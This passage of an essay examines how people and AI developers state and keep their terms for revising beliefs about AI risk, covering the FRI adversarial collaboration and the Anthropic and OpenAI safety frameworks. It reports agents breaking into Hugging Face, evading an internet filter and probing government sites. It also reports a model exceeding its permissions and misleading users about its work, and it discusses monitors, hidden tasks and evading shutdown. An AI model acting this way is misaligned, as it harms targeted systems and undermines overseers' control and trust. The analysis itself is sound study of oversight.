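The expected shift measures how much the writer stands to learn. It ignores direction, because upward and downward shifts would otherwise cancel out. A staged test that would move the writer only three points up or down has an expected shift of three points, so the audit deserves eight times as much attention by this measure. But if there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone will publish an adequate audit, its expected shift falls to six points.

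For any question with two possible answers, a quicker way to calculate the expected shift is 2q(1 − q)D, where q is the chance of one answer and D is the distance between the beliefs that the two answers would lead to. For the audit, this is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 50, or 24 again. So a question is most informative when its answer is uncertain and would make a big difference to your beliefs.

### Testing published cruxes

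Few of the cruxes people publish about AI risk would meet these standards. The five in the table come from *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* and its comments.

| Crux | Could observation settle it? |
|---|---|
| The year in which AI reaches human level | Yes, but only with an agreed definition, and perhaps too late to be useful |
| Whether AIs could together defeat humanity if they wanted to | Not safely |
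| Whether AI will "greatly upset" the balance between attack and defence for weapons of mass destruction | Partly, through trials of how much AI helps each side, once somebody defines "greatly" |
| How much better GPT-5 is than GPT-4 | Yes, but the commenter doesn't say how much better it would have to be |
| Whether a tool that explains the behaviour of one GPT model also works on the next without significant work | Yes, once somebody sets a limit on the work |

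The post describes its cruxes as a few informal examples, so it would be unfair to treat them as finished predictions. Still, the GPT-5 item is too vague to settle a disagreement. Both models have been out for some time, and people who expected a large improvement and people who expected a small one could still both claim to be right. The item about the tool is the closest to a usable test, because researchers could time how long it takes to adapt the tool to a new model.

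One commenter went further and attached probabilities to six claims, with notes on how their forecasts would change if the claims proved false. They are 95% sure that it is easy to turn AI models into agents and that nobody can prevent people from misusing a model they have downloaded. If this were false, their probability of catastrophe would fall by at least half. But the expected shift from investigating it is small, because they are already nearly certain of the answer. If their probability of catastrophe is 20% (an invented figure) and would fall to 10%, the expected shift is only one point. A question that barely meets the post's 5% rule has an expected shift of less than half a point. People who list cruxes should therefore work out the expected shift before they decide which ones to investigate.

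The same commenter gives a little less than 90% to the claim that the strongest models will remain "remarkably corrigible", meaning roughly that they will let people correct them and switch them off. If that were false, the commenter's probability of catastrophe would jump "by a lot". Anyone could argue afterwards about whether a model had been remarkably corrigible or only fairly so. A more usable version might be:

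- **Claim:** When an outside evaluator tells the three strongest released models to stop halfway through a long task, none of them continues in more than 1% of at least 1,000 runs per model. A ranking named today decides which models are the strongest.
- **Confidence:** 88%.
- **If false:** The probability of catastrophe rises from 20% to 35%.
- **If true:** It falls to 18%.
- **Date:** 31 December 2027. If nobody has run the test by then, the question stays open.
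- **What will not count:** A single transcript of a model that refuses to stop, or a developer's own description of its model as safe.
- **Side assumption:** The models don't stop merely because they recognise a test. The evaluator should report separately the runs in which they mention one.

The 20%, 35% and 1% are again invented, but the 18% follows from the other numbers, since 0.88 × 18 + 0.12 × 35 is about 20. The expected shift is 3.6 points. This version is narrower than the original, because a model might stop when told to and still resist people in other ways. The commenter might reject it for that reason, which would show which part of "corrigible" mattered to them.

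### When the decisive evidence may come too late

Another question in the original post is whether the world could agree to pause AI development "given a clear enough signal", and whether that signal would come in time. For some claims, the only conclusive evidence would be the disaster they predict, so people have to decide whether to prevent AI systems from escaping human control before seeing whether they do.

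People who aren't worried can ask for proof that could arrive only when it was too late to act on. Worried people can explain away every quiet year by saying that the danger is still to come, which makes their claim as hard to refute as Adler's. Both sides can do better by naming earlier signs that would be much more likely if the danger were real than if it weren't.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI agent will escape its developer's control and cause a disaster within ten years. They choose an early sign to watch for over the next two years: an agent in ordinary use switches off its own monitoring without being told to, and the staff don't notice for at least a day. They put the chance of seeing this at 70% if the disaster is coming and 20% if it isn't. The overall chance of seeing it is then 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 25%. If it happens, their estimate of the chance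 of disaster should rise to 0.07/0.25, or 28%. If two years pass without it, their estimate should fall to 0.03/0.75, or 4%. Averaged over both outcomes, the estimate changes by nine points, long before the ten years are up.

Two years without the sign count as evidence only if somebody has been looking for it, so the statement should name who would find the sign and who would publish it. The writer should also decide now what they would support if their probability were 28% and if it were 4%, since the sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to act.

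Someone might object that the most dangerous agents would hide such behaviour. If so, the chance of seeing the sign before a disaster might be 25% instead of 70%, close to the 20% chance of seeing it when no disaster is coming. Two years without the sign would then lower the belief only from 10% to about 9%. But seeing the sign would raise it only to about 12%, so anyone who makes this objection also has to accept that the sign would be little cause for alarm.

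People who object that dangerous agents would go unnoticed need evidence that doesn't depend on an agent being open about what it does. Developers already tell models to carry out secret tasks and count how often monitors catch them. If the monitors miss more of these tasks with each new model, misbehaviour is becoming easier to hide, whether or not any model has yet hidden something without being told to. If the monitors keep catching nearly all of them, even when outsiders design the tasks, the objection is much weaker.

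## Do people and institutions revise their views on the terms they set?

Writing down what would change your mind helps only if you act on it when the evidence appears. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get people who disagree about AI to write such terms together. It recruited 22 people with very different views on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence should change each side's views.

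Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven, who were concerned about the risk, were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, had recommended or approved. In the study, "existential catastrophe" meant human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

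Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On each call, both people had to summarise the other's view before looking for cruxes.

The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the news may have narrowed the gap as much as the debate did.

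### How the study scored a crux

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one due by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For each question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of a catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated the probability of a catastrophe if the answer was no, using the rule that the probabilities after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the participant's current estimate.

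The expected shift would measure the value of each question in percentage points, but on that measure a sceptic at 0.1% could never expect to move more than a fraction of a point. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic measure instead, which gives more weight to changes between very small probabilities. With C for the crux coming true and U for the catastrophe, it is

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

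Here D is the distance between a new belief p and an old belief q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In one of the study's examples, Alice gives a catastrophe a 20% chance. She also gives a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it can, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it can't, she will lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the distances of these new estimates from 20% are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the value of the question is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217. The question therefore has about 2% of the maximum possible value, which was a high score in this study.

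### The strongest cruxes

The table shows the median answers to six of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't average out exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk of catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk of catastrophe if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
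| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system because it sought power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
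| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Each side's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning other superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned participants. These questions show whom the participants trust, but they don't identify an observation that would change those people's minds, and if all the superforecasters waited for one another, none of them would change their view.

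The median person on either side would learn nothing about the risk from finding out whether AI speeds up US economic growth, writes academic articles and popular apps, or has to pass government tests before release, even though these topics are often discussed.

The METR question did most to bring the sides together. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both a quick version and a longer one. In a typical pair, "Blake" put the risk at 0.2% and "Yael" put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If METR didn't find them by the deadline, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. The pair's combined estimate was a 22% chance of such a finding, which makes the average later gap 21.7 points, about one point smaller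 than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%, which seems to come from their logarithmic measure.)

So even the best shared crux would resolve very little of the disagreement, mainly by making the concerned participants less worried if nothing happened. The sceptics had set demanding terms. A finding by METR would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1%. Two escalating disasters caused by AI, the second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, would raise it to 1.3%.

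That may not be stubbornness, because the study's definition of a catastrophe excludes almost everything short of extinction. But the groups also disagreed about a less extreme outcome. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%.

### Why neither side moved much

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two sides were not talking past each other, since each could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarise an argument without understanding it deeply.

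Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap between the two sides. The answer to the best single question would give at least half of the concerned participants only about 5% of the information an oracle could give them, and at least half of the sceptics only about 10%.

The long-term forecasts show that much of the disagreement is about when things will go wrong. Both sides thought AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, close to the concerned participants' 40%.

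Rosenberg and colleagues also describe differences that go beyond AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long chains of theoretical reasoning. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

The selection of participants probably affected the results too. The sceptics had already stayed below 1% through an earlier forecasting tournament that exposed them to arguments about AI risk, so they were unlikely to include people who were easy to persuade. With only 22 participants, the exact ranking of most questions is also uncertain. The study tested how people respond to arguments and imagined findings, which may differ from how they respond to real findings.

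### Which questions have been settled?

Events in 2026 have already made some of the questions harder to judge. One is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after the system seeks power, and hacking on its own initiative counts as seeking power. OpenAI stopped many of its research runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it is unclear whether pausing a model's work counts as an attempt to disable it. The answer could matter a good deal, because the median concerned participant's estimate would be 30% after a yes and about 18% after a no.

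Another question is whether AI will solve one of several famous problems, including the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In October 2026, The Next Web wrote about an OpenAI claim concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. A panel of researchers would have to decide whether the key parts of a solution came from an AI system. Even a clear yes would hardly change the participants' estimates, and it would leave the median concerned participant slightly less worried than a no would.

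The METR question still looks open. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack covers why the agents broke in and how they worked together, but it does not include findings on all three abilities. The third ability is also ambiguous, because a model could make itself hard to switch off either by renting computers from several companies to run copies of itself or by breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder.

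The participants don't appear to have published new forecasts since the study, so nobody knows whether the events of 2026 have moved them.

### Experts who lose their own bets

Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the study, had earlier tested whether experts keep to terms they have set. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists how likely an event was if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. These answers give a likelihood ratio. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock could calculate how much each expert should revise their view under Bayes' rule.

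Experts whose view had done well usually became more confident in it, as they should. Those whose view had done badly lowered their confidence much less than their own earlier answers required. Some said the event they had predicted had almost happened or would still happen later. Others blamed a shock nobody could have foreseen, or argued that their mistake had been the safer one to make.

Any of these excuses can be true, but experts mostly used them when their predictions had failed. A sceptic who said AI would take decades to do something it now does can also use the excuse about timing, by replying that the important ability is still decades away.

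An adversarial collaboration in psychology went better. Daniel Kahneman and a colleague had reported in 2010 that people's day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with Barbara Mellers as the neutral third party, and published *Income and emotional well-being* in 2023. They found that happiness levels off only among the least happy fifth or so of people, and continues to rise for most others. Kahneman's earlier questions had mostly detected unhappiness, because so many people gave the happiest possible answers.

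Both sides had been partly right, and both revised their claims. Data that could settle their disagreement already existed, an advantage that the participants in the AI study lacked because their dispute was about 2100.

### Forecasters who marked their own work

A forecast with near-term dates can be graded much sooner. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate AI research within a few years and then far exceed human ability. In early 2026, the authors graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on track.

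At 65% of the predicted pace, a development expected in two years would take a little over three. The exercise shows the benefit of making specific predictions, but the 65% figure depends on how the authors chose to combine very different measures, and somebody else might have reached a different one.

During 2025, they pushed back their estimates of when AI will automate programming. In April 2026 they brought the estimates forward again, partly because METR's time horizons had been growing faster. People who follow the evidence should sometimes be surprised in each direction, so these reversals are a better sign than postponing the date by a year every time. They also show how uncertain each date is.

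Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers who doubt that anyone can usefully estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence, hold the opposing view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, over decades, as electricity did. Later that year, they and some of the *AI 2027* authors published a list of points they agreed on, including that a strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed within this decade. This is a real condition for abandoning their view, but an earlier sign would be more useful, because this one will be met only when such AI already exists and is in use.

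### Promises with conditions

An if-then commitment is an institution's promise to take a stated action if a stated finding appears. It serves the same purpose as a person's written statement of what would change their mind. Karnofsky, whose bed net investigation was discussed earlier and who has since joined Anthropic, gave an example in a 2024 essay. If an AI model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that consumers could not easily get that help.

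People who disagree about the danger can both accept such a promise, because it requires little if the danger never appears. Its value depends on whether the condition is clear, who decides whether it has been met, and whether the institution can change the terms when they become burdensome.

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic made this pledge in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out safety levels, modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic was to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

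The policy had its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the third level of safeguards. Anthropic applied them as a precaution, so the promise had some effect. But about a week before the release, it had narrowed the security requirement for that level to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. Whatever the reasons, the change made the requirement easier to meet just as it came into force.

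Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the original pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and a plan of safety goals.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that nobody would benefit if the company stopped while its competitors carried on. Anthropic also argued that the science of evaluation had not produced the clear lines the first policy needed.

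The second reason fairly describes the evidence, as the disputes over Anthropic's weapons tests show. The first is harder to accept as a reason for changing the terms, because competition was predictable in 2023. A pledge that lapses when rivals are close will lapse when the company is most tempted to break it. But if a careful developer paused and a careless one took its place, people might be less safe. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the policy, found the change understandable but worried that without a fixed trigger, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

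Anthropic announced the change and had not reported any finding that would have obliged it to pause, so in that narrow sense it didn't break its promise. But outsiders will find the new condition harder to check, because it depends on how far ahead Anthropic is as well as on what its models can do. By May 2026 the company had also reworded its threshold for novel weapons, shortly before applying it to Mythos 5.

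#### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI changed its rules well before they were tested. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, rated the risk that remained after safeguards. The company could release a model only if that risk was "medium" or below, and develop a model further only if the risk was "high" or below.

OpenAI announced a revision of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*). In the revised version, the company promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient. A critical AI Lab Watch post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to models at the highest level, Critical. For hacking, the framework's interim rule was to halt further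 development until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards.

A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. This is more precise than most thresholds, though someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many".

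The table shows what OpenAI did in the summer and autumn of 2026. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Date | Finding or event | Action |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is at the Critical level | Pause of Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security controls |
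| 18 August | Same concerns | Largest planned training run stays on hold, and OpenAI says it will revise its framework |
| 28 August | New security and safety requirements are in place | Large training run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is at the Critical level | Plan to release Astra soon, with limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities |
| Late September | An agent gets round internet restrictions during training | Wider pause for the most capable models |
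| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra falls short of a safety requirement | OpenAI holds the model back |

OpenAI published its August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after it reached its preliminary conclusion, acting quickly on a possibility without waiting for proof. But it paused only the activities that did not meet its new controls, not all of them. The framework's wording can be read to allow this, because the halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified the safeguards, which it was doing at the time. The commitment would have been stronger if OpenAI had specified those safeguards before it had a model to apply them to.

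OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) both confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The evidence included a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in 12 attempts, so the case for release also depends on filters, monitoring and restrictions on who can use its strongest abilities.

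OpenAI also built traps from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to get into forbidden systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. By the rule of three, no attempts in 100 such tests would still allow a true rate of up to 3%, and Astra might have detected the traps. The contrast with Sol is still strong evidence of improvement under these conditions.

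The first framework would have required more before release, because safeguards would have had to bring the risk down to "medium". OpenAI dropped that rule almost 16 months before the Astra finding, so the finding can't have prompted the change. The next revision could be a response to it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, 11 days after the preliminary finding, that the company was rewriting the framework. A company should learn from an incident, and the new version could be stricter. Readers can check whether it is by comparing the old and new definitions of Critical and what each requires.

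#### A rule with a time limit

OpenAI makes its clearest if-then commitment in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

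This rule specifies the trigger, the people responsible, the deadline and what happens if they are unsure. The framework's thresholds leave much more to judgement. But the rule operates inside the company, so outsiders can't see how often it is triggered or whether staff keep to the deadline. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, which gives the company a reason to cut back if no incidents occur for a while.

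The two-week pause followed an attack that showed OpenAI's isolation and monitoring were too weak. No threshold in the framework triggered the pause. Rules based on what a model can do may therefore miss dangers that come from how the company runs its tests.

#### The later pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The trigger for the September pause is less clear. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the company itself will judge when to end the pause.

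At about the same time, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's work on safety systems, explained that the model did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within the limits and permissions it had been given, and that in tests it was also more inclined to mislead users about what it had or hadn't done (Origo, *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki*, 2026). OpenAI may still use the underlying model as a basis for further training.

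News reports can make such a decision sound more or less final than it is. The headline of Hale (2026) was *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, but the summary said only that the model "likely faces delays". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of taking more time to meet the company's safety standards.

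The same post describes new reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and then to the public. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI has also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since appeared, so at least some of the work OpenAI paused in September must have restarted.

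OpenAI gave up a planned launch when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and that is better evidence than any promise that the company will act on a bad result. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work. To judge whether OpenAI kept to its terms, an outsider would need to know the required level, when OpenAI set it, and how GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored against it.
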